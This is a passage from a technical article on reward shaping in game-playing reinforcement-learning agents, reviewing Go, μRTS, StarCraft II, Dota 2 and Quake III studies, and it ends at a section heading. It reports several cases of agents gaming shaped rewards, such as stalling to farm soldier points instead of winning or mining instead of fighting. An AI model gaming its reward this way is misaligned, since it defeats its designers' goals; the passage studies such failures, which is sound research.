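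More accurate labels can make an extra training signal much more useful. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero's move predictions partly on the best moves from a perfect solver, leaving the search and the game result unchanged. In Chomp, players take bites out of a rectangle and try not to eat the poisoned corner. On a 10-by-11 board, ordinary AlphaZero made mistakes in all 60 games, while the version trained with solver labels played all 60 perfectly. In Connect Four, neither version played a perfect game, but solver labels raised the share of best moves from 78.5% to 84.9%. A solver's answers are a far better guide than a disc count, so these gains are little evidence about the value of training on material. They show that designers can give an agent more to learn from while rewarding only the result.

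### Margin of victory in Go

Go also decides the winner by a final count. Players capture stones during the game, and at the end each side scores the points it occupies or surrounds. The second player also gets a fixed compensation, typically 7.5 points. A designer could use the final margin as the reward, which ranks every win above every loss but also makes a large win worth more than a small one.

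In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) modified Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaZero's predecessor, to predict and maximize the score difference on a 9-by-9 board instead of the chance of winning. After 1.4 million games of self-play it had stopped improving, and it lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur. Several times it reached a balanced position and then played so aggressively to increase its margin that it lost.

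The reward gives an agent reason to do this. Suppose one plan is certain to win by half a point, while another has an even chance of winning by 20.5 or losing by 10.5. The risky plan has an average margin of 5, so the agent chooses it even though it loses half the time. Pasqualini and colleagues say only that the behaviour may have been a direct effect of the training. The program was weak in other ways too, and rarely gave up a few stones for a better result. It scored 48% against an intermediate version of a comparable program trained on wins, and 15.5% against a stronger version.

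A margin reward can also help. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared two searches of 400 simulations in Carcassonne, a tile-laying game. The search that used score difference won 93 of 100 games against the one that used only wins, draws and losses. The extra information in the score difference may help a limited search more than the bias toward big wins hurts it.

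KataGo, a Go program by David Wu, combines the result with a limited reward for the margin. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives a win a value of 1 and a loss −1, then adds

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

where x is the final margin, b is the width of the board, and c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 afterwards. The arctangent curve flattens at both ends, so the score term always stays between −c and c. With c = 0.5, a 19-by-19 board and x₀ = 0, the totals are:

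| Final margin | Result | Score term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win by 57 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Win by 19 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Win by 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Loss by 0.5 | −1 | −0.01 | −1.01 |

Every win totals more than 0.5 and every loss less than −0.5, so a loss never scores higher than a win. KataGo can still risk a win for a larger margin. With the values in the table, it would give up a certain half-point win for a chance to win by 19 points if the risk of losing by half a point were below about 11%. Before each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the score its network currently predicts, so small, likely gains near that score count for more than unlikely large ones.

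This changes the search's objective, whereas Boeckx and Neyt adjusted only its estimates of the result. KataGo's network predicts the winner and the score separately, and the search combines the two predictions. The score term didn't prevent very strong play. After 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, a program that had used about 50 times as much computation.

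How much the score term contributed is less clear. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the announcement from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, reports that the term sped up learning as far as the firm had tested. The term also let KataGo play reasonably in handicap games, where one side starts with an advantage. In the paper, Wu trained a version that didn't predict the score or who would own each point. That version needed about 1.65 times as much training as the full program to reach the same strength. But the score term depends on the score prediction, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of predicting the score from that of pursuing it.

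Training only on wins also has a drawback. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, note that such agents often play carelessly when they are far ahead, and occasionally fail to win those games. They replace the hand-chosen value of a margin with a ranking, so an outcome that beats 70% of recent training games scores 0.7. The designer only has to put the outcomes in order. However, the narrowest win then scores hardly more than the narrowest loss, because they are adjacent in the ranking. Schmidt and colleagues offer an optional gap between wins and losses to correct this, but the designer has to choose its size by hand.

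## A small strategy game in which one soldier paid more than victory

In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) repeated the warning that a chess agent may learn to capture pieces instead of winning, using an example in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for a win and 1 for each captured piece. They then trained agents in a small strategy game where the reward for a single soldier was larger than the reward for winning.

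μRTS (pronounced "micro-RTS") is a simplified real-time strategy game in which both sides gather resources, build armies and fight without taking turns. Workers harvest resources and carry them to a base, which can produce more workers. Workers can also build barracks, which produce combat units. A player wins by destroying all the enemy's units and buildings.

In the hardest of the three tasks, DefeatRandomEnemy, the agent played on a 10-by-10 map against an opponent that acted at random, except that it was five times as likely to attack, harvest or return resources as to do anything else. An untrained agent will seldom beat even this opponent by trial and error. At each step it picks a unit, a type of action and a direction or target, which makes about 92 million combinations before the program rules out the invalid ones.

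Huang and Ontañón therefore also trained agents on these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 |
| Producing a combat unit | +7 |
| Issuing a valid attack | +1 |
| Harvesting a resource | +1 |
| Returning a resource to the base | +1 |
| Producing a worker | +1 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 |
| Bringing the nearest unit closer to the enemy base | +0.2 per square |

In a workshop version of the paper, Huang and Ontañón leave out the reward for returning resources. Neither version lists a penalty for losing, so an agent that loses seems only to miss the 5 points for winning.

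The reward for approaching the enemy base is close to potential-based shaping. If the nearest unit moves away, the agent loses what it earned, so this term can add at most about 2.5 points in a game on this map. The other rewards are not taken back. When a soldier dies, the agent keeps the 7 points and can earn another 7 by replacing it. The agent also earns the attack reward for ordering an attack, whether or not the attack destroys anything.

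### Seven points for a soldier, five for a win

Excluding points from workers, a quick win without soldiers is worth 5 points. An unfinished game with one soldier is worth 7, and one with ten soldiers is worth 70, equal to 14 quick wins. Comparing two such games before training, as Knox and colleagues recommend, would have revealed the problem.

Winning also ends the agent's income. Suppose the agent can win now, or spend n steps producing a soldier and then win. Huang and Ontañón used a discount factor of 0.99, so if the soldier's reward and the win both come after n steps, the second plan is worth

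(7 + 5) × 0.99ⁿ

This is more than 5 if n is 87 or less. If n is 33 or less, the soldier is worth more than an immediate win even if the agent never wins.

The reward from soldiers eventually runs out, because soldiers cost resources and the map has a limited supply. An ideal learner would use up the resources and then win, but a win that late adds almost nothing to the return from the start of the game. In this version of μRTS, the agent normally makes one decision every ten time steps, so a win at time step 6000 is 600 decisions away, and discounting reduces its 5 points to about 0.01.

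Huang and Ontañón published what they present as a typical recording of an agent trained on these rewards. The agent built workers, barracks and soldiers and attacked the enemy, but at time step 6000 it still hadn't won. An agent trained by their own method was about to win at time step 440.

The first agent failed to finish a game against a random opponent. Huang and Ontañón don't say the agent lost, so the recording is evidence of stalling, not of losing as in their chess example.

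Some agents trained on the same rewards did better by learning a worker rush, an early attack with workers that efficiently beats a random opponent. Others concentrated on harvesting and producing units. Huang and Ontañón suggest that the different styles earned similar amounts of shaped reward. If so, training would have done little to favour the agents that won.

### Letting a helper choose the moves

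Action guidance, the method Huang and Ontañón propose, keeps the shaping rewards but gives them to a second agent. It works as follows:

1. The main agent learns only from the result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The helper learns from the shaped rewards in the table.
2. At every step, the program picks at random which of the two chooses the move. At first it picks the helper 95% of the time.
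3. Both agents learn from the same games, each from its own rewards.
4. After a set period, the helper's share of the moves falls steadily, in most versions to zero. The main agent then plays by itself.

The helper chooses most of the early moves, so the main agent's updates need a correction. Suppose the helper chooses a move 10% of the time and the main agent would choose it 2% of the time. The move then appears five times as often as it would in the main agent's own play, so the correction weights it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2.

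The exact method multiplies these ratios over the whole game, which makes learning very erratic. A hundred ratios of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred ratios of 1.1 to almost 14,000, so a few games would outweigh all the others. Huang and Ontañón instead use one ratio per move. They also limit how far an update can push the policy, using the clipping rule from PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common learning algorithm. These changes make the correction approximate but much steadier.

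The main agent gets no reward for soldiers, so it has no reason to prefer one to a win. Discounting still gives it a reason to win quickly. With one decision every ten time steps, a win at time step 440 is worth 0.64 when discounted to the start of the game, and a win at time step 6000 is worth about 0.002.

In early trials, the main agent sometimes learned nothing useful. Huang and Ontañón suspected that too many of its updates came from stretches of play without reward, which made it settle too early on a narrow range of moves. They added a rule that skips an agent's update when its latest batch of play contains no reward for it. Their online report, also titled *Action Guidance*, compares a failed run without the rule to a run with it. By about 500,000 steps, the failed run's choice of moves had become less varied, which fits their explanation, though this is only one pair of runs.

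### Results and failed settings

The other two tasks were simpler. In LearnToAttack, the agent earned 1 for each valid attack, and the shaped version added a reward for approaching the enemy base. In ProduceCombatUnits, it earned 1 for each soldier. The shaped version raised this to 7 and added 1 for each building, harvest and return of resources.

Huang and Ontañón tried three schedules for the helper. In the long one, it chose 95% of the moves for 2 million steps, and its share then fell to zero over 7 million. The short schedule used 800,000 steps and 1 million. In the mixed schedule, the share stayed at 95% for 2 million steps, fell to 50% over another 2 million and remained there, so the helper still made half the moves at the end. (Their list of settings gives a total of 1 million training steps, which can't be right for these schedules. The learning curves run to 10 million.)

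The table gives the average reward in each task, counted without shaping, over ten runs with different random seeds.

| Training method | LearnToAttack | ProduceCombatUnits | DefeatRandomEnemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 3.30 ± 5.04 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Task reward only, with skipping | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Shaped reward | 10.00 ± 0.00 | 9.57 ± 0.30 | 0.08 ± 0.17 |
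| Guidance, long | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 8.31 ± 2.62 | 0.11 ± 0.35 |
| Guidance, long, with skipping | 11.00 ± 0.01 | 6.96 ± 4.04 | 0.52 ± 0.35 |
| Guidance, mixed | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 9.67 ± 0.17 | 0.40 ± 0.37 |
| Guidance, mixed, with skipping | 10.67 ± 0.12 | 9.36 ± 0.35 | 0.30 ± 0.42 |
| Guidance, short | 11.00 ± 0.01 | 2.95 ± 4.48 | −0.06 ± 0.04 |
| Guidance, short, with skipping | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 9.48 ± 0.51 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |

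The paper doesn't define the number after ±, but it appears to be the standard deviation. Three runs at 11 and seven at 0 would give exactly the first entry, 3.30 ± 5.04, so about three of those ten agents probably learned to attack and the rest never did.

In DefeatRandomEnemy, a score of 1 would mean winning every game. Agents trained on the shaped reward scored 0.08 and those trained on the result alone scored −0.07, so shaping helped a little, if at all. Agents trained using the long schedule with skipping scored 0.52, meaning wins outnumbered losses by 52 in every hundred games. (The workshop version gives 0.57.) The gap between 0.52 and 0.08 is about three and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although this was the best of six versions of the method that Huang and Ontañón tried. They don't report draws and losses separately, so we can't tell from the averages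 how many of the other shaped agents stalled and how many lost.

Action guidance also failed in several settings. Without the skipping rule, the long schedule scored only 0.11 in DefeatRandomEnemy, hardly better than shaping. The short schedule, with or without the rule, did no better than training on the result alone. The helper probably withdrew before the main agent had learned to win. Huang and Ontañón suggest that harder tasks need a longer handover.

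The skipping rule was also unreliable. In ProduceCombatUnits, it raised the short schedule's score from 2.95 to 9.48 but lowered the long schedule's from 8.31 to 6.96 because a few runs broke down. Huang and Ontañón call the evidence for the rule inconclusive.

A longer handover can also delay soldier production, a drawback that the scores don't show. In ProduceCombatUnits, agents trained on the shaped reward harvested everything on the map before producing any soldiers, probably because the harvesting rewards were easier to find. One of them had three soldiers at time step 1410. With the short schedule and skipping, the main agent learned to harvest and produce soldiers at the same time, and had three at time step 890. Both methods produced about the same number of soldiers in the end, but the second agent would be better prepared for an early attack. With the long schedule and skipping,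 the main agent kept the helper's habit of harvesting first.

### Fading out the shaping reward

A simpler remedy is to train one agent on the shaped reward and gradually shrink the shaping part to zero. Designers can keep the reward for winning at 5 and multiply all other rewards by k, lowering k from 1 to 0 during training.

With these rewards, most of the fade would do little good. Ten soldiers in an unfinished game earn 70k, which is more than a quick win earns until k drops below 1/14, or about 0.07. If k falls at a steady rate, the agent spends 93% of the fade with an incentive to build ten soldiers instead of winning. By the end, it may have had too little practice at finishing games to learn how from the result alone. Starting with smaller shaping rewards, or slowing the fade near the end, would give it more time to learn to win.

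In action guidance, the main agent's reward is correct from the first step and stays the same, so its estimates of future reward don't go out of date as they do in fading each time k changes. Fading needs only one agent and no correction for which agent chose the move, so it is easier to build. Both methods depend on a schedule, and both can pass on habits from the shaped reward. Huang and Ontañón didn't test fading, so their results can't show which works better.

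Action guidance more closely resembles Behboudian and colleagues' method of fading out advice, because in both methods the designer's hints affect which moves the agent tries but don't change its reward.

### Later work in μRTS

The next year, both researchers returned to ordinary shaping, with different numbers. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) gave 10 points for a win, −10 for a loss and 4 for a combat unit. *Transformers as Policies for Variable Action Environments* (2023) kept the 10 and −10 but listed no reward for combat units. The newest of these rewards is in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026).

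| Work | Win | Unfinished game | Attack | Combat unit | Units worth as much as finishing with a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Ontañón, 2020 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| *Transformers as Policies*, 2023 | 10 | 0 | 1 | none | – |
| Leenders and colleagues, 2026 | 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20 |

Even the 2021 reward could favour stalling. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can collect more reward from other useful behaviour than from winning. They avoided making the reward for winning much larger because, anecdotally, very large rewards can make learning worse. Their best agent still won 91% of its games on a single map against a pool of 13 programs, including past competition winners. It trained for 63 hours on one machine.

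The shaped return was also a poor guide to which agents won. Runs that differed only in random seed usually earned similar shaped reward, but their win-loss records could differ drastically. The researchers trained four agents with each method and picked the best by wins and losses. If they had chosen by shaped return, they could easily have picked a much weaker one.

One weakness of the best agent is closer to the textbook warning, because the agent lost. An opponent called Droplet would destroy the agent's first barracks. The agent then kept trying to build another until it ran out of resources, and Droplet won with what it had saved. The reward for combat units, which only barracks can produce, may have encouraged this. Huang and colleagues instead point out that the agent rarely lost its first barracks against other opponents, so it had little practice at recovering. Training a version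 without the unit reward could have separated the two explanations, but they didn't do this.

Imitation can also get an agent through the early stage of training, as Huang and Ontañón's helper did. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes the first agent trained by deep reinforcement learning to win the game's annual competition, which hand-written programs had mostly won before. After the competition, Goodfriend trained an agent to copy other programs' recorded games, and used the same games to teach it to predict wins and losses. The agent could then continue learning from the result alone, without a hand-made reward.

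Small shaping rewards don't rule out strong play either. Leenders and colleagues trained an ordinary PPO agent on the 2026 reward in the table, and it won at least 96% of its decided games against nine of twelve opponents. It won all 100 games against the winner of the 2024 competition, but only 1% of decided games against Goodfriend's agent. These percentages leave out draws, so they could miss the kind of stalling seen in 2020. The researchers also warn that a policy that scores higher on their shaping terms need not win more often.

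Their main experiment shows how an agent can meet a target without doing what the designer wanted. They trained another agent to follow orders such as "offense", with separate rewards for obeying. By the end of training, it met the criterion for "offense" in 79% of the periods they counted. They then compared games where they ordered "offense" with games where they ordered a defence from the same kind of position. The army advanced no further under "offense". The agent had often received that order in situations where it would have met the criterion anyway, so the success rate was weak evidence that the order had any effect.

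## StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Quake III

μRTS is a small model of commercial games that last much longer and offer many more choices. Between 2017 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI trained agents on three of these larger games. In each one, the agents could collect points or resources long before anyone won, and the researchers had to decide whether to reward them for it.

### Mining instead of fighting in StarCraft II

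In StarCraft II, two players mine resources, construct buildings and raise armies on a map that each can only partly see. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. In their 2017 paper *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues trained agents on one of two rewards. One was the game's result, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The other was the change in the game's built-in score, which human players see on the final screen.

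That score adds up the player's unspent resources, research, units and buildings. Mining raises it, and losing a unit or building lowers it. Training a soldier leaves it unchanged, since the soldier counts for as much as the resources spent on it. Destroying enemy forces adds nothing, because the score counts only the player's own side.

Rewarding changes in this score repeats the chess example's error of leaving out the last deduction, except that here the agent got no reward for the result. An agent that destroyed the enemy base would earn nothing for it and would stop earning reward from mining.

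The agents played on a single map against the easiest of the game's ten built-in opponents, and games ended in a draw after 30 minutes. Vinyals and colleagues tried three kinds of neural network, with 100 training runs for each method and 600 million steps per run, but no agent learned to win a single game.

Most of the score-trained agents kept their starting workers mining and built nothing. The most successful result-trained agent played Terran, a side whose buildings can fly, and lifted them out of the enemy's reach. The easy opponent then struggled to win within 30 minutes, so the agent often got 0 for a draw instead of −1 for a loss.

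The mining is limited evidence that agents will pursue score at the expense of winning. The mining agents had no reason to attack, but they weren't pursuing the score well either. Extra workers would have brought in more minerals over half an hour. But buying a worker doesn't change the score at first, and an untrained agent's clumsy orders interrupt the workers it already has, so doing nothing looks like a local optimum. In a smaller task that rewarded only collected resources, just one of the three kinds of network learned to train more workers. Rewarding the result instead of the score wouldn't have brought the agents more wins, since the agents trained that way didn't win either.

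Rewards for kills caused no such trouble when killing was the whole task. In another of the small tasks, nine marines fought four enemy creatures called roaches. The agent earned 10 points for each roach killed and lost 1 for each marine. Whenever it killed all the roaches, four new ones and five more marines arrived. The agent could keep collecting rewards until time ran out, but the task had no separate victory for it to neglect. The best agents averaged about 100 points, compared with 41 for a DeepMind game tester and 215 for a top-ranked human player.

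Agents that could already win provide better evidence of a conflict between score and victory. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that the built-in score and the win rate didn't always rise together, especially against easy opponents. In training at difficulty level 2, an agent trying to improve its score could pass up an attack on the enemy base and lose its best opportunity to win.

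The same researchers found that a win/loss reward worked well against easy opponents but relatively poorly at level 7. A learner beats easy opponents often enough to learn from the win/loss reward alone, so adding a score is mainly a distraction. The score's faults are easiest to see against easy opponents, which is probably also where it is least useful.

### AlphaStar's reward

In 2019, DeepMind announced that its agent AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe its reward in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* as the match result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. The agent earned no reward for mining or for destroying enemy units.

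AlphaStar still had help from human games. It first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discouraged it from straying too far from the policy learned by imitation. The main agents also earned extra rewards for following a strategy taken from a human game. One of these rewards depended on how many edits it would take to turn the list of the agent's first 20 buildings and units into the human's list. Each type of reward for following the human strategy was active only 25% of the time.

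These are shaping rewards too, but they are less risky than a reward for each unit. An exact match earns the highest possible score, so building more and more soldiers doesn't help. The program also kept a separate value function for each reward, so its estimate of the game's result didn't include the imitation rewards. The imitation rewards could still pull the agent towards a human plan when a different one would win more often.

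To measure how much the human data mattered, the AlphaStar team ran smaller experiments on one map, with both players using the same faction. The ratings below are on an Elo scale where a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" opponent scores 418.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
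| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar was still weaker than the very easy opponent after ten billion steps. Even after imitation gave it a good start, reinforcement learning added only 84 points until a penalty was used to keep its play close to that of humans. AlphaStar shows that an agent can play excellent StarCraft without a material reward, but it is poor evidence that rewarding only the result would have been enough without human data.

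### OpenAI Five's reward table

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, in which each player controls a powerful character called a hero. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing enemy heroes and creeps, the computer-controlled soldiers that march towards each base. A team wins by destroying a large building in the enemy base. A typical game lasts about 45 minutes and requires about 20,000 decisions for each hero.

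Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how OpenAI trained a team called OpenAI Five by self-play. They wrote a detailed reward table at the start of the project, based on team members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. These are its main rows:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | Every hero on the team |
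| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Landing the last hit on a creep | −0.16 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |

The overall incentive to kill a hero is positive, even though the table's entry for a kill is negative. The killer also collects gold and experience, which the table rewards separately, and the negative entry corrects for this. For example, a kill that brought 200 gold and 200 experience would earn 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.0. Last hits work the same way. Berner and colleagues estimate that the whole reward for a last hit is about 0.4 after a deduction of 0.16, so the gold and experience must be worth about 0.56.

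A hero can earn the gold reward repeatedly because new creeps keep arriving, and it keeps the reward even after spending or losing the gold. Each last hit is worth 0.4, so 13 would earn a hero slightly more reward than winning. The designers based the reward table loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledge that its guarantees don't apply. They also added three rules that change how the rewards work during a game.

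The program subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so equal gains cancel and the rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero. The two teams therefore can't raise their joint total by farming each other, as two chess agents could if each earned a bonus for trading queens. But a team that leads in gold and then loses the game can still earn a positive total if its lead was large enough.

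The program also shrinks every reward except the one for the result as the game goes on, multiplying it by

0.6^(T/10)

where T is the time in minutes. After half an hour, a barracks is worth 1.3 instead of 6. Berner and colleagues did this because heroes grow much stronger during a game and collect far more in its later stages, so without the adjustment training would concentrate on those stages. The rule also makes winning count for more relative to everything else, just when a team may be in a position to win.

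The reduction greatly weakens the incentive to stall. In the smaller comparison runs, the agents discounted future rewards over a horizon of 180 seconds, so delaying a certain win by one second reduced its value by about 5/180, or 0.028. If only gold and the win counted, and gold kept its full reward, a team would gain by waiting whenever its heroes earned, on average, at least about 280 more gold per minute than the enemy's. With the reduction that applies at minute 30, the lead would have to be about 1,300 gold per minute.

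The last rule shares rewards within a team. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where the designers call τ "team spirit". Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing. At τ = 0, that hero keeps it all. At τ = 0.5, it receives 0.6 and each teammate 0.1, and at τ = 1 all five receive 0.2. The goal was full sharing, since the team wins or loses together, but selfish rewards make it easier for a beginner to tell which of its actions helped. In tests of early training, τ = 0 worked best at first and 0.5 worked best somewhat later.

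### What the Dota rewards missed

OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions 2–0 in April 2019, with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes available. Its reward was clearly good enough to produce very strong play, but Berner and colleagues describe two cases in which the reward did not match good play.

At one stage, the agents preferred to move as a group of five along one of the map's three main paths, called lanes, and fight anyone they met. This brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because they gave up the resources in the other lanes. The researchers call this a large local minimum, meaning the same kind of trap as a local optimum. They responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random and deducting 0.15 points for every second a hero spent in the wrong one. Before the time adjustment, a minute in the wrong lane lost an agent 9 points, nearly twice the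 reward for winning. A later test showed that the rule had made little difference, so the agents might have escaped the local minimum without it.

In the other case, a team member replaced 128 learned numbers in the network with zeros while fixing a bug. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original, but its shaped reward was about the same. Berner and colleagues believe training had never found the improvement because it made so little difference to the shaped reward. They don't know why zero worked so well. A designer who watched only the shaped reward would have had no reason to keep the stronger agent.

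In a smaller experiment, they also trained an agent with the game's result as its only reward. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached a rating of 155, compared with about 100 for the program, on a scale where a 10-point lead means winning roughly 85% of games. The agent learned much more slowly than one with the shaped reward. It played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game.

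This experiment changed the discounting as well as the reward, giving the result-only agent a horizon of one hour instead of 180 seconds. A win 40 minutes away is worth about half its full value with the longer horizon, but less than two millionths with the shorter one. With the original setting, a reward for the result would have had almost no influence on play that far from the end. The researchers report only one such run. It stopped far below the rating of 254 that the champion version reached after much more training, so it doesn't show how strong an agent trained on the result alone could have become.

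### Rewards tuned by winning in Quake III

DeepMind's project in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game, adjusted the agents' rewards based on how often they won. In capture the flag, a player takes the flag from the opponents' base and carries it home. Hitting an opponent, called tagging, sends them back to their own base and makes them drop the flag if they have it. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents for teams of two on maps that changed every game.

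The game already had a points system:

| Event | Default points |
|---|---|
| Capturing the opponents' flag | 6 |
| A teammate capturing it | 5 |
| Tagging an opponent who has the flag | 2 |
| Tagging any other opponent | 1 |
| Picking up the opponents' flag | 1 |
| Returning one's own flag | 1 |
| Getting tagged, or opponents capturing the flag | 0 |

With these points as the reward, an agent can earn more in a loss than in a win. An agent that picks up and captures the flag in a 1–0 win earns 7 points if it does nothing else. An agent that tags opponents eight times earns at least 8, even if its team loses 0–1, because an enemy capture doesn't reduce its reward. Tagged players return to the game, so an agent can keep earning points by tagging them. Jaderberg and colleagues don't report that any agent preferred tagging to winning.

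Their own agents, called FTW (For The Win), used a reward with two levels. At the lower level, each agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning from 13 kinds of game event, with its own weight for each. Its objective was

E[Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ)]

where ρₜ is the event at step t, w(ρₜ) is the agent's weight for that event, and E stands for the average over games. At the upper level, the objective was the probability that the agent's team would win. No agent used that probability directly to choose its moves. It determined which agents, and which weights, survived.

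DeepMind trained 30 agents at once, with random starting weights, in matches against one another. From time to time, the program compared two agents using ratings based on their match results. If one was weaker by a set margin, the weaker agent copied the other's policy, weights and learning settings. Each copied weight or setting then had a 5% chance of being raised or lowered by 20%. The agent played at least 1,000 games before the program could change them again.

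An agent that collected many tags but lost its matches would therefore tend to disappear, along with the weights that had encouraged it. But the designers had decided in advance which events were good and which were bad, and selection couldn't reverse those choices, because changing a weight by 20% never changes its sign. If they had wrongly marked an event as good, selection could only shrink its weight towards zero. It also couldn't add a reward for a useful event missing from the list of 13.

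Early on, the agents had a large weight for picking up the opponents' flag, which is an easy step towards a capture. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for enemy captures doubled. The agents also began to defend their base more. Nobody had to schedule the decline in the flag pickup reward by hand, as a designer would with a shrinking capture bonus.

### How much the tuned rewards helped

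FTW agents reached a rating well above that of strong human players. The best agents trained on the default points levelled off below the strong human players, and agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of tuning, because the FTW agents also had a different network, part of which worked on a slower timescale.

A test called fetch separates these changes better. Teams of two collected flags with no opponents on the map, and Jaderberg and colleagues counted the flags per match:

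| Training method | Flags |
|---|---|
| Self-play, default points | 9 |
| Population of 30, default points | 14 |
| Population of 30, tuned weights | 23 |
| Population of 30, tuned weights, two-timescale network | 37 |

Replacing the default points with tuned weights raised the count from 14 to 23, with the network unchanged. However, fetch measures navigation and teamwork and leaves out the fights in which a bonus for tags might do harm. The default points were also designed for human players' scoreboards, so a team that set the weights by hand for training, as OpenAI did, might have narrowed the gap.

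Discounting probably hurt the result-only Quake agent badly. The listed settings are a discount factor of 0.99 and 15 decisions per second. If that agent used them too, a win one minute away was worth only 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.0001, of an immediate win. OpenAI had extended the horizon to an hour for its result-only experiment, and its agent did learn. The Quake agent's failure is therefore weaker evidence against rewarding only the result than it seems.

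### Dropping, balancing or tuning the points

The results show the drawbacks of each project's way of handling in-game points, but not which way is best, because the three projects used different games and amounts of computing power.

If designers remove material rewards, as AlphaStar's did, the agent can't collect points instead of winning, but it needs another way to reach its first wins. AlphaStar had nearly a million human games to learn from, and DeepMind trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 specialised processors. In a game without records of human play, a designer might use a helper agent, as in action guidance, or train on many more games. Imitation also discourages the agent from finding good strategies that human players have overlooked, because it penalises the agent for straying from human play.

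Hand-balanced points require no human games, and a single agent can learn from them. The designers have to understand the game well enough to notice overlaps, such as the gold that comes with a kill, and the incentive depends on the whole set of rules, not on the individual rows. OpenAI's 128 zeros show that a good table can still fail to reward an improvement in winning. Measuring win rates separately can reveal this gap, but it won't train the agent to close it.

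Adjusting the reward weights based on which agents win directly addresses the gap between collecting rewards and winning, but it requires training a whole population. Each of DeepMind's 30 agents played about 450,000 games. Jaderberg and colleagues warn that the selection is greedy, so a change that would help only much later may disappear before it does. It is also hard to keep the population varied, and agents that all play alike can share a weakness that none of them exploits. Selection also copies policies and reward weights together, so a harmful weight can survive for a while because it belongs to an agent that plays well for other reasons.

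Some later methods aim to automate the design without a population. Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, train a second agent, the Shaper, to choose extra rewards for the agent that plays. At each step the Shaper picks a number aₜ, and the player receives

aₜ − aₜ₋₁/γ

After discounting, this is γᵗaₜ − γᵗ⁻¹aₜ₋₁, so each number cancels at the next step, just as potentials do. Mguni and colleagues set the number to zero whenever a period of shaping ends, so no extra reward is left for the player to collect. They prove that this shaping doesn't change the best policy.

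The Shaper's objective is the player's total reward, minus a penalty each time it turns shaping on, plus a bonus when the player visits unfamiliar positions. Since the extra rewards cancel, the Shaper can't do well just by adding large ones. In Quake, by contrast, the rewards for events remain in the player's total, and only selection keeps them aligned with winning. Mguni and colleagues report faster learning than competing shaping methods on tasks with rare rewards. But the player and the Shaper have to learn at the same time, and early in training the Shaper may add rewards that mislead the player.

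A fixed potential takes fewer resources when designers already know what they want to encourage. Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, used potentials in capture the flag between two simulated boats. A boat lost points for crossing the edge of the field but got no signal as it approached, so they added a potential that helped it learn where the boundaries were. They report faster learning and higher scores than without shaping. Part of their motivation was the resources needed to train AlphaStar, although they mistakenly give its training time as 44 weeks instead of 44 days.

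Some more recent work keeps the designer involved. In capture the flag, a designer could use the alignment score that Muslimani and colleagues tested in 2026 to spot a reward that ranks a defeat with eight tags above a narrow win.

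## Generals.io: material rewards that helped, and an agent that did without them

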